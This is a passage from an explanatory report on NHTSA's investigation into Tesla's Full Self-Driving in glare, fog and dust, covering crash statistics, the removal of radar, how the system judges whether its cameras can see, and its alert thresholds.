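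The monthly totals would still help NHTSA interpret the growing number of crash reports. Lambert (*Tesla's record month*, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) described further deaths in the federal records. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with air bag deployments from January to September, and found that this number had grown in a year by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads.

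These totals combine FSD with Autopilot, and they are a poor measure of risk without the number of miles driven. Electrek reported that Tesla's FSD mileage roughly doubled in the first four months of 2026, from 14 million to 29 million miles a day. Motorhead concludes that crashes have grown faster than miles. NHTSA could check that conclusion with the monthly figures if it can tell from the unredacted reports which cars were using FSD.

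Senators Markey and Blumenthal urged NHTSA to require companies to routinely disclose the miles their vehicles travel, the operating conditions, and the data behind any public safety claim. If the required conditions included glare and fog, these disclosures could eventually provide the missing mileage figures needed to calculate crash rates in those conditions. NHTSA has described the Standing General Order as an early warning of possible defects, not a means of comparing companies' safety records. The senators also asked whether NHTSA had independently evaluated Tesla's safety claims, and requested an answer by July 6.

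### How much nine crashes could show

Even if Tesla had reported every relevant crash and knew exactly how many miles its cars had driven on FSD in poor visibility, nine crashes would give only a rough rate, because the number of rare events varies by chance. With the same underlying risk and mileage, one period might have six crashes and the next twelve.

Statisticians usually describe such counts with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given long-run average, assuming that crashes are independent and the underlying risk is constant. For nine observed crashes, the 95% interval for the long-run average runs from about 4 to 17. The chance of nine or more crashes would be 2.5% if the true average were 4.1, and the chance of nine or fewer would be 2.5% if it were 17.1.

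If the nine crashes had happened over a hypothetical 100 million miles of FSD driving in poor visibility, the best estimate of the rate would be one crash every 11 million miles, but the interval would run from one every 24 million to one every 6 million. If people driving themselves in the same conditions crashed once every 12 million miles, the data could not show whether FSD was twice as safe or half as safe.

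Tesla's European statistics have a similar weakness. Webull, citing Reuters, reported in September 2026 that Teslas on FSD had been in 12 collisions there, against 627 for manually driven Teslas. After adjusting for distance, Tesla calculated that FSD was 4.1 times less likely to be in a collision. Given chance variation in the 12 FSD collisions alone, the true factor could be from about 2.3 to 7.9. Tesla had claimed a factor of 5.2 in July, and chance could easily explain the drop.

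More crashes would narrow the range only slowly. If ODI added all six incidents it is assessing, the total would be 15 and the interval would run from about 8 to 25, still a threefold difference. Counting only crashes since July 2024, to match the mileage NHTSA requested, would leave at most five of the original nine, and the interval for five crashes runs from about 2 to 12.

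## Tesla's decision to drop radar

Tesla put a forward-facing radar in every car it built from October 2014 until the spring of 2021. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so it still works in sun glare. FSD has used cameras alone since July 2021. NHTSA is now asking Tesla for records, including an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us," that could show what the company knew about the limits of the camera-only design in poor visibility.

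### Radar and cameras together

Tesla first used radar to supplement the cameras. In a 2016 blog post, *Upgrading Autopilot*, the company announced that new software would make radar a "primary control sensor" whose detections no longer had to be confirmed by the camera. A car could then brake for an object that its camera had missed. Tesla pointed out that radio waves at the radar's wavelength "travel easily through fog, dust, rain and snow," according to ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers*.

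Tesla was also open about radar's faults. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, and Fortune (2016) reported that the bottom of a soda can on the road can look to radar like "a large and dangerous object." People reflect radio waves more weakly, and wood and plastic hardly reflect them at all. Bridges and overhead signs can look like obstacles in the car's path.

Tesla planned to deal with the bridges and signs by building a map of harmless objects. Its cars would record the position of each stationary object the radar detected and compare when they would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a "whitelist." Just Auto reported that the cars would at first brake only gently on radar evidence alone, and at full force only when the system estimated the probability of a collision at about 99.99%.

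In 2016, Tesla argued that radar helped in fog and dust and that software could control the radar's false alarms, but five years later the company dropped radar.

### The removal, model by model

According to Claims Journal (2021), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said on an April 2021 earnings call that radar was one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to remove. On May 25, Tesla announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would come without radar, starting with that month's deliveries. The North American Model S and Model X followed in mid-February 2022, according to Motor Authority, while cars for other markets kept radar longer.

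The first camera-only cars could do less than the ones they replaced. Electrek (2022) reported that Tesla limited their automatic steering to 75 mph until May 2022. Krisher (2021), writing for the Associated Press, reported that NHTSA removed the check marks on its website that credited the two models with automatic emergency braking and three other safety features. Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to withdraw its top award.

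Tesla replied that the features still worked and that the testers had not yet rated the new version, according to Teslarati. Thubron reported in *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* that by October 2022 the company was stating that camera-only cars had kept or improved their safety ratings. Those ratings provide little evidence of how the cars perform in glare or fog, because testers normally run standard braking tests in clear conditions.

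Tesla also stopped using the radar in cars that already had one, starting with FSD. Version 9 of FSD, which Tesla released to a small group of drivers in July 2021, took no input from radar, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Autopilot and the active safety features in some older cars kept using radar for about another year.

In the 2021 and 2022 Model S, Autopilot and the active safety features later switched from radar to camera data, starting with software version 2022.20.9, according to Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023). In the bulletin, Tesla described the radar as "unnecessary" and told technicians to unplug it. An owner therefore cannot tell from the presence of a radar unit whether the car uses it.

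In October 2022 Tesla also began leaving out ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to measure the distance to nearby objects. Each car had 12 of them in its front and rear bumpers, according to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*. Tesla removed them from the Model 3 and Model Y first and planned to remove them from the Model S and Model X in 2023. Cars use these sensors mostly for parking and other low-speed maneuvers, so removing them matters little when a car approaches stopped traffic at highway speed.

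Tesla may have partly brought back radar. A December 2022 filing with the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio equipment, indicated that Tesla would start fitting radar again the following month, according to CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*. Any new radar does not seem to have changed how FSD works, since NHTSA still described the system in March 2026 as relying "exclusively" on cameras. In its July letter, the agency asked what part each sensor had played in every version of FSD's detection strategy from 2020 through 2026. The answer should settle whether FSD has used any new radar.

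### Coarse radar and needless braking

The best argument for removing the radar is that the kind Tesla had has trouble telling a stopped car from other stationary objects. Conventional automotive radar measures distance and relative speed well but gives only a crude idea of an object's shape and height. It works best on a moving car ahead, because few other things on the road return an echo with that speed. A stopped car's echo is harder to pick out because signs, bridges and guardrails are stationary too. If the software brakes for all of these echoes, the car will keep slowing down for bridges, but if it ignores most of them, the radar will be of little use when there is a stopped car in the lane.

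The radar Tesla dropped in 2021 may not have been a reliable backup. At Rimrock, the Model Y hit a stopped Toyota and a pedestrian, both difficult targets for conventional radar. The older unit might have detected the Toyota, but the software might still have discarded the echo.

If the argument is right, needless braking, known as phantom braking, should also have become rarer after Tesla removed the radar. Musk had said it would, according to the title of a Tesla Motors Club forum thread, *Elon tweets "pure vision" will solve phantom braking*. But complaints to NHTSA about phantom braking rose from about 1.5 a month to about 36. Carscoops reported 107 in three months, against 34 in the 22 months before the removal.

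Complaints are a rough measure because they rise with the number of cars on the road and with press coverage. They do not show that camera-only cars braked needlessly 23 times as often, or how dangerous the braking was. NHTSA closed its investigation of the braking in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Even so, an increase this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that radar was the main cause. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told the Washington Post that the loss of radar was a big part of the problem, but not the only cause.

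### When two sensors disagree

Musk also objected more generally that radar made the combined system worse. He wrote to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise," and that pure vision would therefore be safer than vision plus radar. Lambert quotes the messages in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*.

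Extra information can do harm if the software combines it badly. Suppose the camera software estimates the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 2 meters, and the radar with a typical error of 4 meters. (These figures are invented and favor Musk's side, since radar usually measures distance better than a camera does.) If the errors are independent, a simple average has a typical error of about 2.2 meters, which is worse than the camera alone.

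A better method gives more weight to the more accurate sensor. Statisticians weight each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, and the error of the combined estimate then follows from

1/σ² (combined) = 1/σ² (camera) + 1/σ² (radar).

Here the camera gets 80% of the weight, and the combined error falls to about 1.8 meters. With the right weights, an independent second sensor never makes the estimate worse, however noisy it is. Musk's objection is therefore an argument about how well Tesla could combine the two sensors, not a general reason to drop one.

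Choosing the right weights is difficult, though, because they change with the conditions. If glare raises the camera's error to 20 meters and the software keeps the camera's weight at 80%, the combined error is about 16 meters, and the radar hardly helps. If the software detects the glare and shifts weight to the radar, the error is just under 4 meters.

Radar would be most useful in a car that can already detect when its cameras are impaired, an ability NHTSA suspects FSD lacks. Restoring radar would not by itself fix the alleged defect, though a large disagreement between the radar and the cameras could help the software detect a problem.

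Two sensors' decisions about whether to brake are harder to average than their distance estimates. If the software brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, false alarms will be rare, but the radar cannot help when glare hides the obstacle from the camera. If it brakes when either sensor detects one, the radar can trigger braking despite the glare, but the car will also brake for soda cans. Tesla moved toward the second rule in 2016 and used the whitelist to limit false alarms. It avoided the choice by removing the radar, but this left the car with nothing to detect obstacles that the cameras miss.

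### Driving by sight

Tesla's last argument is that people drive by sight on roads designed for it, so a car with cameras and a good enough neural network should be able to drive too. In 2022, Electrek described this as the idea behind the company's approach. The argument has some merit, since people do drive without radar and FSD's cameras cover every direction at once.

But human drivers also have trouble seeing in glare and fog, as the first collision at Rimrock showed, so a camera-only car that matched human sight would have the same weakness. Reza Hoseinnezhad, a professor at RMIT University in Melbourne who works on autonomous systems, accepts that people navigate by sight but calls Tesla's reliance on cameras "fundamentally flawed" in RMIT's *Tesla under US road safety investigation ahead of 2026 fully driverless vehicles*.

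Most other companies working on self-driving cars chose differently. In NDTV's *Tesla Drops Radar; Is Autopilot System Safe?*, Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expressed the common industry view that cars should use every kind of sensor and combine them. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Each has its own weakness in bad weather, and how well each performs has to be measured rather than inferred from human eyesight.

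### The warnings from engineers

In March 2023 the Washington Post reported that Musk had overruled several Tesla engineers who tried to stop the company from removing radar. They feared more crashes if raindrops or bright sunlight obscured the cameras, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Some were "aghast" and asked a former executive they trusted how to talk Musk out of it, according to Just Auto's summary of the report.

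Futurism noted that the Post's sources were anonymous former employees. They were recalling events from about two years earlier, and no emails or meeting notes from the time are public. Their account is still plausible, because outsiders were raising the same concern in 2021. Within days of the announcement, Reuters' *Tesla drops radar; is Autopilot system safe?* (2021) reported that many people in the industry doubted a camera-only system could cope with darkness, sun glare and bad weather. Tesla almost certainly knew of the objection, regardless of who raised it inside the company.

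The former employees also described a financial motive, saying that radar was expensive, supply chains were failing, and Musk wanted to bring the cost down. CarExpert adds that he saw no need to combine camera and radar data. The technical argument could still be right, but the financial motive is a reason to look for tests that Tesla ran before deciding.

### What Musk conceded

Musk conceded in messages to Lambert that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision," but said that no such radar existed. Lambert replied with examples of high-definition radars that were already available, and Musk did not answer that point.

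In the exchange, Musk conceded that high-resolution radar plus vision is safer, but he maintained that ordinary radar made the system less safe. Electrek overstates this concession when it says he privately admitted that radar plus vision is safer. His position is consistent, and it does little to undermine the 2021 decision to remove the old unit.

It does much less to justify Tesla's later choices. High-resolution or "imaging" radar returns many more points than conventional radar and measures height as well as direction, so it can better distinguish a stopped truck from the bridge above it. Lambert writes that such radar is now everywhere. If that is right, Musk's stated reason for going without it no longer applies, and Tesla would need another, such as cost or the difficulty of combining the data. Tesla may have tests showing that its cameras are now good enough to make even good radar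 redundant, but it has not published any for glare, fog or dust.

### "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla gave NHTSA the document called "Radar Saves Us" in response to the agency's first information request, from November 2024. That request covered all of Tesla's tests and studies related to the alleged defect, and any design changes. The public learned of the document only from NHTSA's follow-up letter of July 2, 2026. In that letter, the agency called it "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only detection.

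Request 4 of that letter seeks nearly everything connected with the document:

- internal communications about why Tesla employees wrote it, how they developed it and who reviewed it, including emails, chat messages and meeting notes
- supporting technical documents, internal reports and safety assessments
- test and validation records, with the origin of any data that came from another system
- an explanation of how the document relates to design changes that affect the alleged defect

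Request 4 is one of eight requests for which NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline by six weeks, to September 23, to give it time to find and compile the material. No answer had appeared in public by early December.

It may never become public. In December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential "in perpetuity." Tesla later claimed confidentiality for the whole of another answer, and the agency put a one-paragraph memo in the public file in its place. *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that no public version of that answer exists.

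Confidentiality may also explain why NHTSA puts the document's title in square brackets throughout the July letter, which gives no reason for them. In an enclosure to the letter, NHTSA tells companies to put brackets around any information they claim is confidential. NHTSA may have copied the brackets from Tesla's submission.

No one outside Tesla and NHTSA knows the document's contents, so commentators have only the title and NHTSA's description to go on. Lambert acknowledges this but guesses that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis by Tesla showing that radar detects things that cameras miss. That is a natural reading, but it could also be an engineer's proposal to bring radar back, or a review of cases in which radar had prevented a collision. The title could even be ironic, or state a claim that the document rejects. NHTSA's description makes it likely that the document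 discusses the weaknesses of cameras, but not that it recommends radar.

### Knowledge and cause

The date of the document may matter as much as its contents. If Tesla's engineers wrote it before May 2021, it could show that the company removed the radar despite a known weakness in its cameras. If they wrote it in mid-2024, when Tesla began updating the degradation detection system after reporting the Rimrock crash, it would be better evidence of how the company responded to the crash than of its decision to remove radar. NHTSA has asked for the creation date, authors and revision history of every file, so it should be able to determine when the document was written.

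The agency also asked for any validation work Tesla did in reduced visibility before or after it went camera-only, and for comparisons between versions of the system. A test from early 2021 that compared cars with and without radar in low sun would be better evidence than former employees' memories. It would also be informative to learn that Tesla ran no such test.

Tesla built the degradation detection system while moving away from radar, which shows that it understood its cameras could lose their view. The system supports the claim that Tesla knew of the risk, but it was also an attempt to address that risk, and the investigation is about whether the attempt was good enough.

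Even an internal admission by Tesla that radar worked better in glare would not show that radar would have prevented a particular crash. At Rimrock, the software would have had to act on a radar echo despite a washed-out camera image, and early enough to stop or slow the car. Radar is more likely to have helped in the additional crashes in which FSD failed to track a vehicle ahead. If those vehicles were moving, even the radar that Tesla dropped in 2021 might well have tracked them, but NHTSA has not said whether they were.

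## How the software judges whether its cameras can see

Without radar, FSD has no other type of sensor to check its cameras against, so the software must judge from the camera images whether they show enough of the road. This is difficult because the software can fail to detect a vehicle either when the road is empty or when a camera is blinded. The degradation detection system is meant to distinguish between the two. Tesla treats the details as confidential, but the general method is standard engineering, and NHTSA's questions give some idea of Tesla's version.

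### From camera frame to warning

A typical degradation detector works like this:

1. The cameras send the software a stream of frames, usually dozens per second.
2. A classifier, normally a neural network, gives each frame or short run of frames a score, for example from 0 for a clear view to 1 for a useless one.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold that engineers have chosen.
4. If the score stays above the threshold for long enough, the car shows a message, sounds a chime, slows down or hands control back to the driver.

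Engineers train the classifier on images labeled, for example, "clear," "fog" or "glare." If people label the images by how hazy they look, the classifier learns to recognize haze. But NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility depends on whether the software can still classify what is ahead. Engineers can train for that too, by running the driving software on a frame and checking whether it found the cars that were there. This requires a separate record of where those cars were, such as frames from a few seconds later, when the Tesla was closer.

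Some problems are easier to recognize than others. Dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past it. Low sun produces a white patch that shifts when the car turns. Fog reduces contrast, especially for distant objects, and a dust cloud may do the same for a few seconds. Harmless scenes can also have little contrast, such as a snowfield or a white truck that fills the frame.

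The software can also monitor its own detections. If it usually detects cars 150 meters away and now detects none beyond 50, visibility may be poor, or the road may be empty. Low confidence in a half-visible car is a useful sign of poor visibility, but if glare hides the car completely, there is no detection to give a low confidence score.

Engineers usually make the software wait before it acts, because a reflection or the shadow of a bridge can degrade a few frames. At 70 mph, a car covers about 103 feet per second. If the software takes half a second to detect glare and another two seconds to confirm it, the car travels more than 250 feet before the driver gets an alert.

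In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognize an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged. It also asked for the time from detection to the driver's alert, and from the alert to disengagement. These figures would help show whether the delay comes from a slow classifier or from a long waiting period, which Tesla could shorten with a simple software change.

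### What NHTSA's questions reveal about Tesla's detector

By July 2026, NHTSA had held Tesla's first confidential answers for a year and a half, so the wording of its questions probably reflects what Tesla had told it. NHTSA asked for the "decision threshold on the confidence value that triggers the alert," which suggests that FSD scores the view and compares the score with a cutoff. It also asked how many images Tesla had used to train and test the system, and how many showed fog, glare or airborne dust. Those questions imply that the detector learned from examples.

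The number of test images matters because a detector can do well overall and still be poor at a rare condition. In a hypothetical example, suppose Tesla tested its detector on thousands of images, but only 40 showed dust, and the detector caught 38 of those. The detection rate for dust would be 95%, but with so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. If all 40 images came from the same dust storm, they would be even weaker evidence of how well the detector handles dust elsewhere. NHTSA asked for ten random training examples of each condition that triggers the system, so its engineers can also see what Tesla counts as glare.

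The agency wants Tesla to list the conditions that FSD recognizes and drives through, those that make it hand control back to the driver, and those it cannot recognize. The last list could largely settle the allegation. If Tesla includes a common condition, such as low sun through a dirty windshield, it will have described the alleged defect. If it lists none, NHTSA can compare that answer with the crash logs.

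NHTSA says Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a metric in passages relevant to the detection system, and it asked Tesla to define the term. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that worked in one version and fails in the next. If Tesla uses the word that way, the metric would reveal new faults but could miss one that had always been there, such as a failure to recognize dust.

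One publicly known output of the system is an alert called "FSD Degraded," which Tesla made less conspicuous in 2024 by changing its color and removing its chime. The alert's existence shows that FSD can detect at least some cases of poor camera visibility.

### The original system and its update

NHTSA has described two versions of the detector, the original from 2021 and an update that Tesla began in June 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it said its findings included updates Tesla had made "in response to known subject crashes." If the June 2024 update was one of these, as the dates suggest, Tesla had looked at one or more of the crashes and decided that the detector needed improvement. This would not mean Tesla had admitted a defect, since companies routinely improve software that already meets their standards.

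In March 2026, about 21 months after Tesla began developing the update, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released it or which cars had received it.

In its July letter, NHTSA used two names that had not appeared in its earlier public documents on the case, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker." NHTSA does not say whether these refer to the 2021 system and the 2024 update.

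| Version or feature | What NHTSA's documents establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Original detection system | Tesla sent it to new and existing cars by software update during the move away from radar | Its internal name |
| Update begun June 28, 2024 | Tesla started work the day after reporting the Rimrock crash | Its internal name, release date and the cars that have it |
| "Legacy Vision Failsafe" | NHTSA calls it an update and asks for its data, errors and threshold | Whether it is the original system |
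| "Vision Failsafe Ranker" | NHTSA asks the same questions, and whether each crashed car had it | Whether it is the update begun in June 2024 |
| FSD version 13.2.1 | Tesla's December 2024 release notes mention camera cleaning and the handling of blocked views | Whether it changed either "failsafe" |
| Direct photon counting | Tesla described it publicly in April 2025 | When it reached cars, and which ones |

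The "Legacy" version is probably the detector from 2021, and the Ranker is probably the June 2024 update. Engineers commonly call a system "legacy" once they have a replacement for it. NHTSA asks whether each crashed car had the Ranker but not whether it had the Legacy version, which would make sense if every car already had the Legacy version. But Tesla could have revised the detector between 2021 and 2024, so the Legacy version could be one of those revisions, and the Ranker could be newer than the June 2024 update.

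The newer system may rank camera images by how clear the view is, though this is a guess from the name "Ranker". In machine learning, a ranker puts items in order, as a search engine does with its results. A ranker for camera images could learn from pairs in which one image is worse than the other. People often agree more easily on which of two pictures is hazier than on how hazy a single picture is, so comparing pairs could produce more consistent labels. The system would still need a cutoff to decide when to alert the driver. Tesla may also be ranking something else, such as the possible causes of a poor view.

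### Three of the nine crashes

Tesla told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is a modest claim, because an earlier alert would count as an effect even if the driver still had too little time to stop.

For the other six crashes, Tesla either concluded that the update would have made no difference or lacked the data to decide. If it would have made no difference, the detector that Tesla improved after a fatal crash would not have changed two-thirds of the known cases. That may be why NHTSA's stated concern covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated."

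A better detector might not have helped, for several possible reasons. The view may have deteriorated too suddenly for any useful warning, as it can in a dust cloud. FSD may have given an alert that the driver did not act on. Or the new version may have missed the same conditions as the old one. Only the last would clearly be a failure of detection. Tesla's analysis of each crash is not public.

The figure of three may overstate how well the update works. Engineers normally test a classifier on cases they did not use to develop it, because a system can learn to handle particular examples without getting better at new ones. If Tesla designed the update around some of these nine crashes, it would very likely help with at least one of them. The six recent incidents that ODI is assessing would be a fairer test if any of those cars had the update.

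NHTSA has asked Tesla for the expected and the actual reduction in crash rate from each change related to the alleged defect. The actual reduction will be hard to calculate because these crashes are rare, but Tesla should have an expected figure if it estimated the benefit before releasing the update.

### Photon counting

Tesla also addresses glare by giving the software better images. On the company's April 2025 earnings call, a Wells Fargo analyst said he understood that glare "kind of blinds the camera" and asked how Tesla would get around glare, fog and dust. Musk replied, "Actually it does not blind the camera," according to the transcript in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He explained that a camera sensor's image normally passes through an image signal processor, which washes out the picture when the camera points at the sun. He said Tesla had made a "big breakthrough"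 by bypassing the processor and using what he called direct photon counting, which would let a car "drive pretty much straight at the sun."

The name is a little misleading, because an ordinary camera sensor does not count individual photons. Light falling on each pixel releases electric charge, and the sensor converts the charge into a number. Up to a limit, doubling the light doubles the number. Musk seems to have meant that FSD's neural networks take these raw numbers as input.

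An image signal processor turns the raw numbers into a picture for people to look at. It fills in color, reduces noise and adjusts contrast, and it usually squeezes a wide range of brightness into a narrower one. That last step can destroy information. Suppose the sensor measures brightness from 0 to 4,095, and that in low sun the road measures 3,700 and a car on it 3,500. If the processor turns everything above 3,400 into pure white, the car vanishes from the picture. The raw numbers still differ by 200, which a neural network could learn to use. (Again, the figures are invented.)

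So Musk's explanation is correct but incomplete. Engineers could also adjust the processor to preserve more detail in bright areas, but using raw data avoids the problem altogether. Raw data cannot help when sunlight has pushed both the road and the car to 4,095, the sensor's limit, because their readings are then identical. A shorter exposure might keep both below the limit, but it would lose detail in the shadows. Finding out how often FSD's cameras reach the limit in low sun would require measurements, and Musk gave no figures.

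Fog and dust are harder because they scatter light from the car ahead out of the camera's view and add stray light from elsewhere. Suppose each pixel receives 10,000 photons, mostly stray light, and the car changes that number by only 20. Photon counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average, here 100, so the car's effect is lost in the variation. Averaging over 100 pixels could cut the variation to 10, and the car would just begin to show. A more distant car covers fewer pixels and would stay hidden. Raw data preserves faint differences that a processor might discard, but it can't recover light that fog or dust scattered away before it reached the sensor.

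Musk's answer reflected this difference. He said Tesla's cars could see in fog "as well as people can, probably better," and then settled on slightly better than the average person. He did not say that photon counting solved the problem of fog, and he did not mention dust.

It is unclear when photon counting reached customers' cars. Musk told investors in April 2025 that the breakthrough had come "some time ago," so some of the cars that crashed may already have had it. The crashes would weaken the idea that photon counting solved glare only if some of those cars had it. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each car had the feature and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

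Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting and, in July 2025, asked the agency to keep it confidential. According to the request, the presentation included data the cameras captured in low visibility and revealed how the company tests its hardware and software. Independent engineers can therefore assess Musk's explanation but not the data.

Photon counting also complicates degradation detection. Suppose the driving software switches to raw data and can detect objects through moderate glare, but the degradation detector still measures glare by how washed out a processed image looks. The detector will then flag views the software can handle. Tesla could prevent these unnecessary alerts by raising the glare threshold, but drivers would lose warnings they needed if photon counting worked less well than Tesla believed. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted the thresholds of either "failsafe"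 because of photon counting.

### New cameras and a stricter check

A year later, the same analyst asked whether photon counting had required new cameras and whether Tesla had fully deployed it. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, answered neither question directly but said that Tesla had changed the cameras "some months ago" and that NHTSA's filing referred to older vehicles, according to EVwire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript* (2026).

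Accounts of this answer differ on which cars got the new cameras. Transport Topics, carrying Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that Tesla had changed cameras on older vehicles to address the issues. But in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Moravy says that the new cameras are "out in newer vehicles." EVwire's transcript also fits better with the new cameras being in newer cars, because Moravy was contrasting the cars that had them with the older ones in NHTSA's filing. That contrast would make no sense if Tesla had already replaced the cameras in the older cars.

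Fitting new cameras to older cars would have begun to repair the cars that NHTSA is worried about. If Tesla only changed the cameras in new production, most of the 3.2 million cars still have the old ones. Moravy did not explain what the new cameras do differently, so it is unclear whether the change is related to glare.

On the same call, Musk also discussed replacing cameras in older cars, but as part of an upgrade to allow unsupervised driving. Tesla installed Hardware 3, a set of computers and cameras, from early 2019 through early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Musk acknowledged that these cars cannot drive without supervision, mainly because the computer's memory is too slow. He offered owners who had bought FSD a discounted trade-in or an upgrade to Hardware 4, which would replace both the computer and the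 cameras. Equibles quotes him as saying that Tesla would need to set up small factories in major cities to do this efficiently.

The 2021 Model Y in the Rimrock crash was built during the Hardware 3 period. An upgrade might well improve such a car's vision, but Musk presented it as a route to unsupervised driving and did not mention the alleged defect. Owners who subscribe to FSD monthly, or who tried it once, might not qualify for it, although NHTSA counts their cars too.

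Tesla has also tightened the software's check on its cameras. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's Autopilot software, said on the call that in recent versions FSD is unavailable if a camera cannot see clearly "because of residue buildup or what have you." Musk added that owners would have to clean the inside of the windshield. A film on the glass scatters sunlight across the image, so the stricter check could prevent some failures in glare. It also gives drivers a clear signal, because they cannot become complacent about FSD if it won't start.

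The check works best for a problem that is present before the drive, such as a dirty windshield, because the software has time to recognize it. Fog or low sun can appear suddenly, even an hour into a drive, and the software must then recognize it within seconds and hand control to a driver who may not expect it. NHTSA's allegation covers this harder situation, and Elluswamy did not say how recent versions handle it.

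### False alarms and missed glare

FSD has to catch nearly every impaired view without constantly alerting drivers whose cameras are fine. This is hard because poor visibility is rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose the cameras have a poor view for one minute in every 500, and the detector flags 95% of those minutes but also 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, the view would be poor for 200 minutes and clear for 99,800. The detector would correctly flag 190 minutes and wrongly flag 998, so only 16% of its alerts would be right. The driver would get a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes.

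Engineers can change this balance by moving the threshold. The middle row of the table below shows the detector just described, and the other rows show what might happen if Tesla set the threshold lower or higher. All the figures are invented.

| Threshold | Poor views flagged | Poor views missed | False alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 99% of poor views, 5% of clear ones) | 198 | 2 | 4,990 | 25 |
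| Middle (95% and 1%) | 190 | 10 | 998 | 5 |
| High (70% and 0.1%) | 140 | 60 | 100 | 0.7 |

With the high threshold, the driver gets a tenth as many false alarms as with the middle one, and most alerts are right, but the detector misses six times as many poor views. A driver would probably find the high threshold much more pleasant, and would have no easy way to notice the extra misses.

A single accuracy figure would hide all this. The middle detector is right about 99.0% of the time, but a detector that never gave an alert would be right 99.8% of the time, because the view is nearly always clear. NHTSA therefore asked for four counts for each "failsafe": poor views flagged, poor views missed, clear views left alone, and clear views wrongly flagged. It also asked for the threshold, and the date and reason for every change to it.

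The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed poor view costs M and a false alarm costs F, an alert is worth giving when the probability p that the view is really impaired satisfies

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should alert the driver whenever that probability exceeds about 2%. Alerts that are right 16% of the time are therefore well worth having on average. The calculation changes if drivers learn from false alarms to ignore the alert, because each false alarm then also makes the true alerts less useful.

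The threshold changes even more if the car brakes, because needless braking on a highway can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless message is a nuisance. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the car should not brake until the probability exceeded a third. A sensible design could therefore have the car show a message at a low score and slow down only at a high one. NHTSA asked for the threshold behind each driver alert, which would show whether Tesla does something like this.

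Tesla could also reduce false alarms by considering where and when the car is driving. The software can use the time and the car's position and heading to calculate whether the sun is low and straight ahead. Suppose the view is impaired for one minute in ten on such stretches. In 1,000 minutes, the middle detector would flag 95 of the 100 poor ones and 9 of the 900 clear ones, or about ten true alarms for each false one, making its alarms much more reliable than at noon. Whether FSD uses this information is not public. It would help less with dust, which can blow across a road at any hour.

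Complaints about phantom braking rose sharply after Tesla removed radar, so the company had good reason to want fewer false alarms. NHTSA asked about every change Tesla had made since April 1, 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking or slowing that followed. It also asked how Tesla made each change and whether the software missed more cases of poor visibility as a result. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase missed cases, as in the table. Better training images or more careful labels could reduce both kinds of error.

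The starting date is about eight months before the Rimrock crash, so the answer could show whether Tesla had made the detector less sensitive before the crashes began. No public evidence shows that it did. NHTSA gave Tesla until August 12, 2026, to describe the detection software and provide its error counts, and until September 23 to provide the record of changes related to false braking. Neither answer was public by early December.

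## Tests of cameras, radar and lidar in glare, fog and dust

How early FSD must warn the driver depends on how quickly its cameras lose their view, and whether Tesla lost much by dropping radar depends on how much farther another sensor would have seen. Both can be partly worked out from physics. Researchers also published many sensor tests in 2025 and 2026, but most were in fog and far fewer were in glare, the reported condition at Rimrock. None of these tests measured Tesla's current software in the conditions of the nine crashes.

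### How glare blinds a camera

Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels, and then even the raw data doesn't distinguish a car from the road. *HDR Merging of RAW Exposure Series for All-Sky Cameras*, a 2025 paper on photographing the sky, reports that the sun's disc is typically too bright for an ordinary sensor to record in a single exposure.

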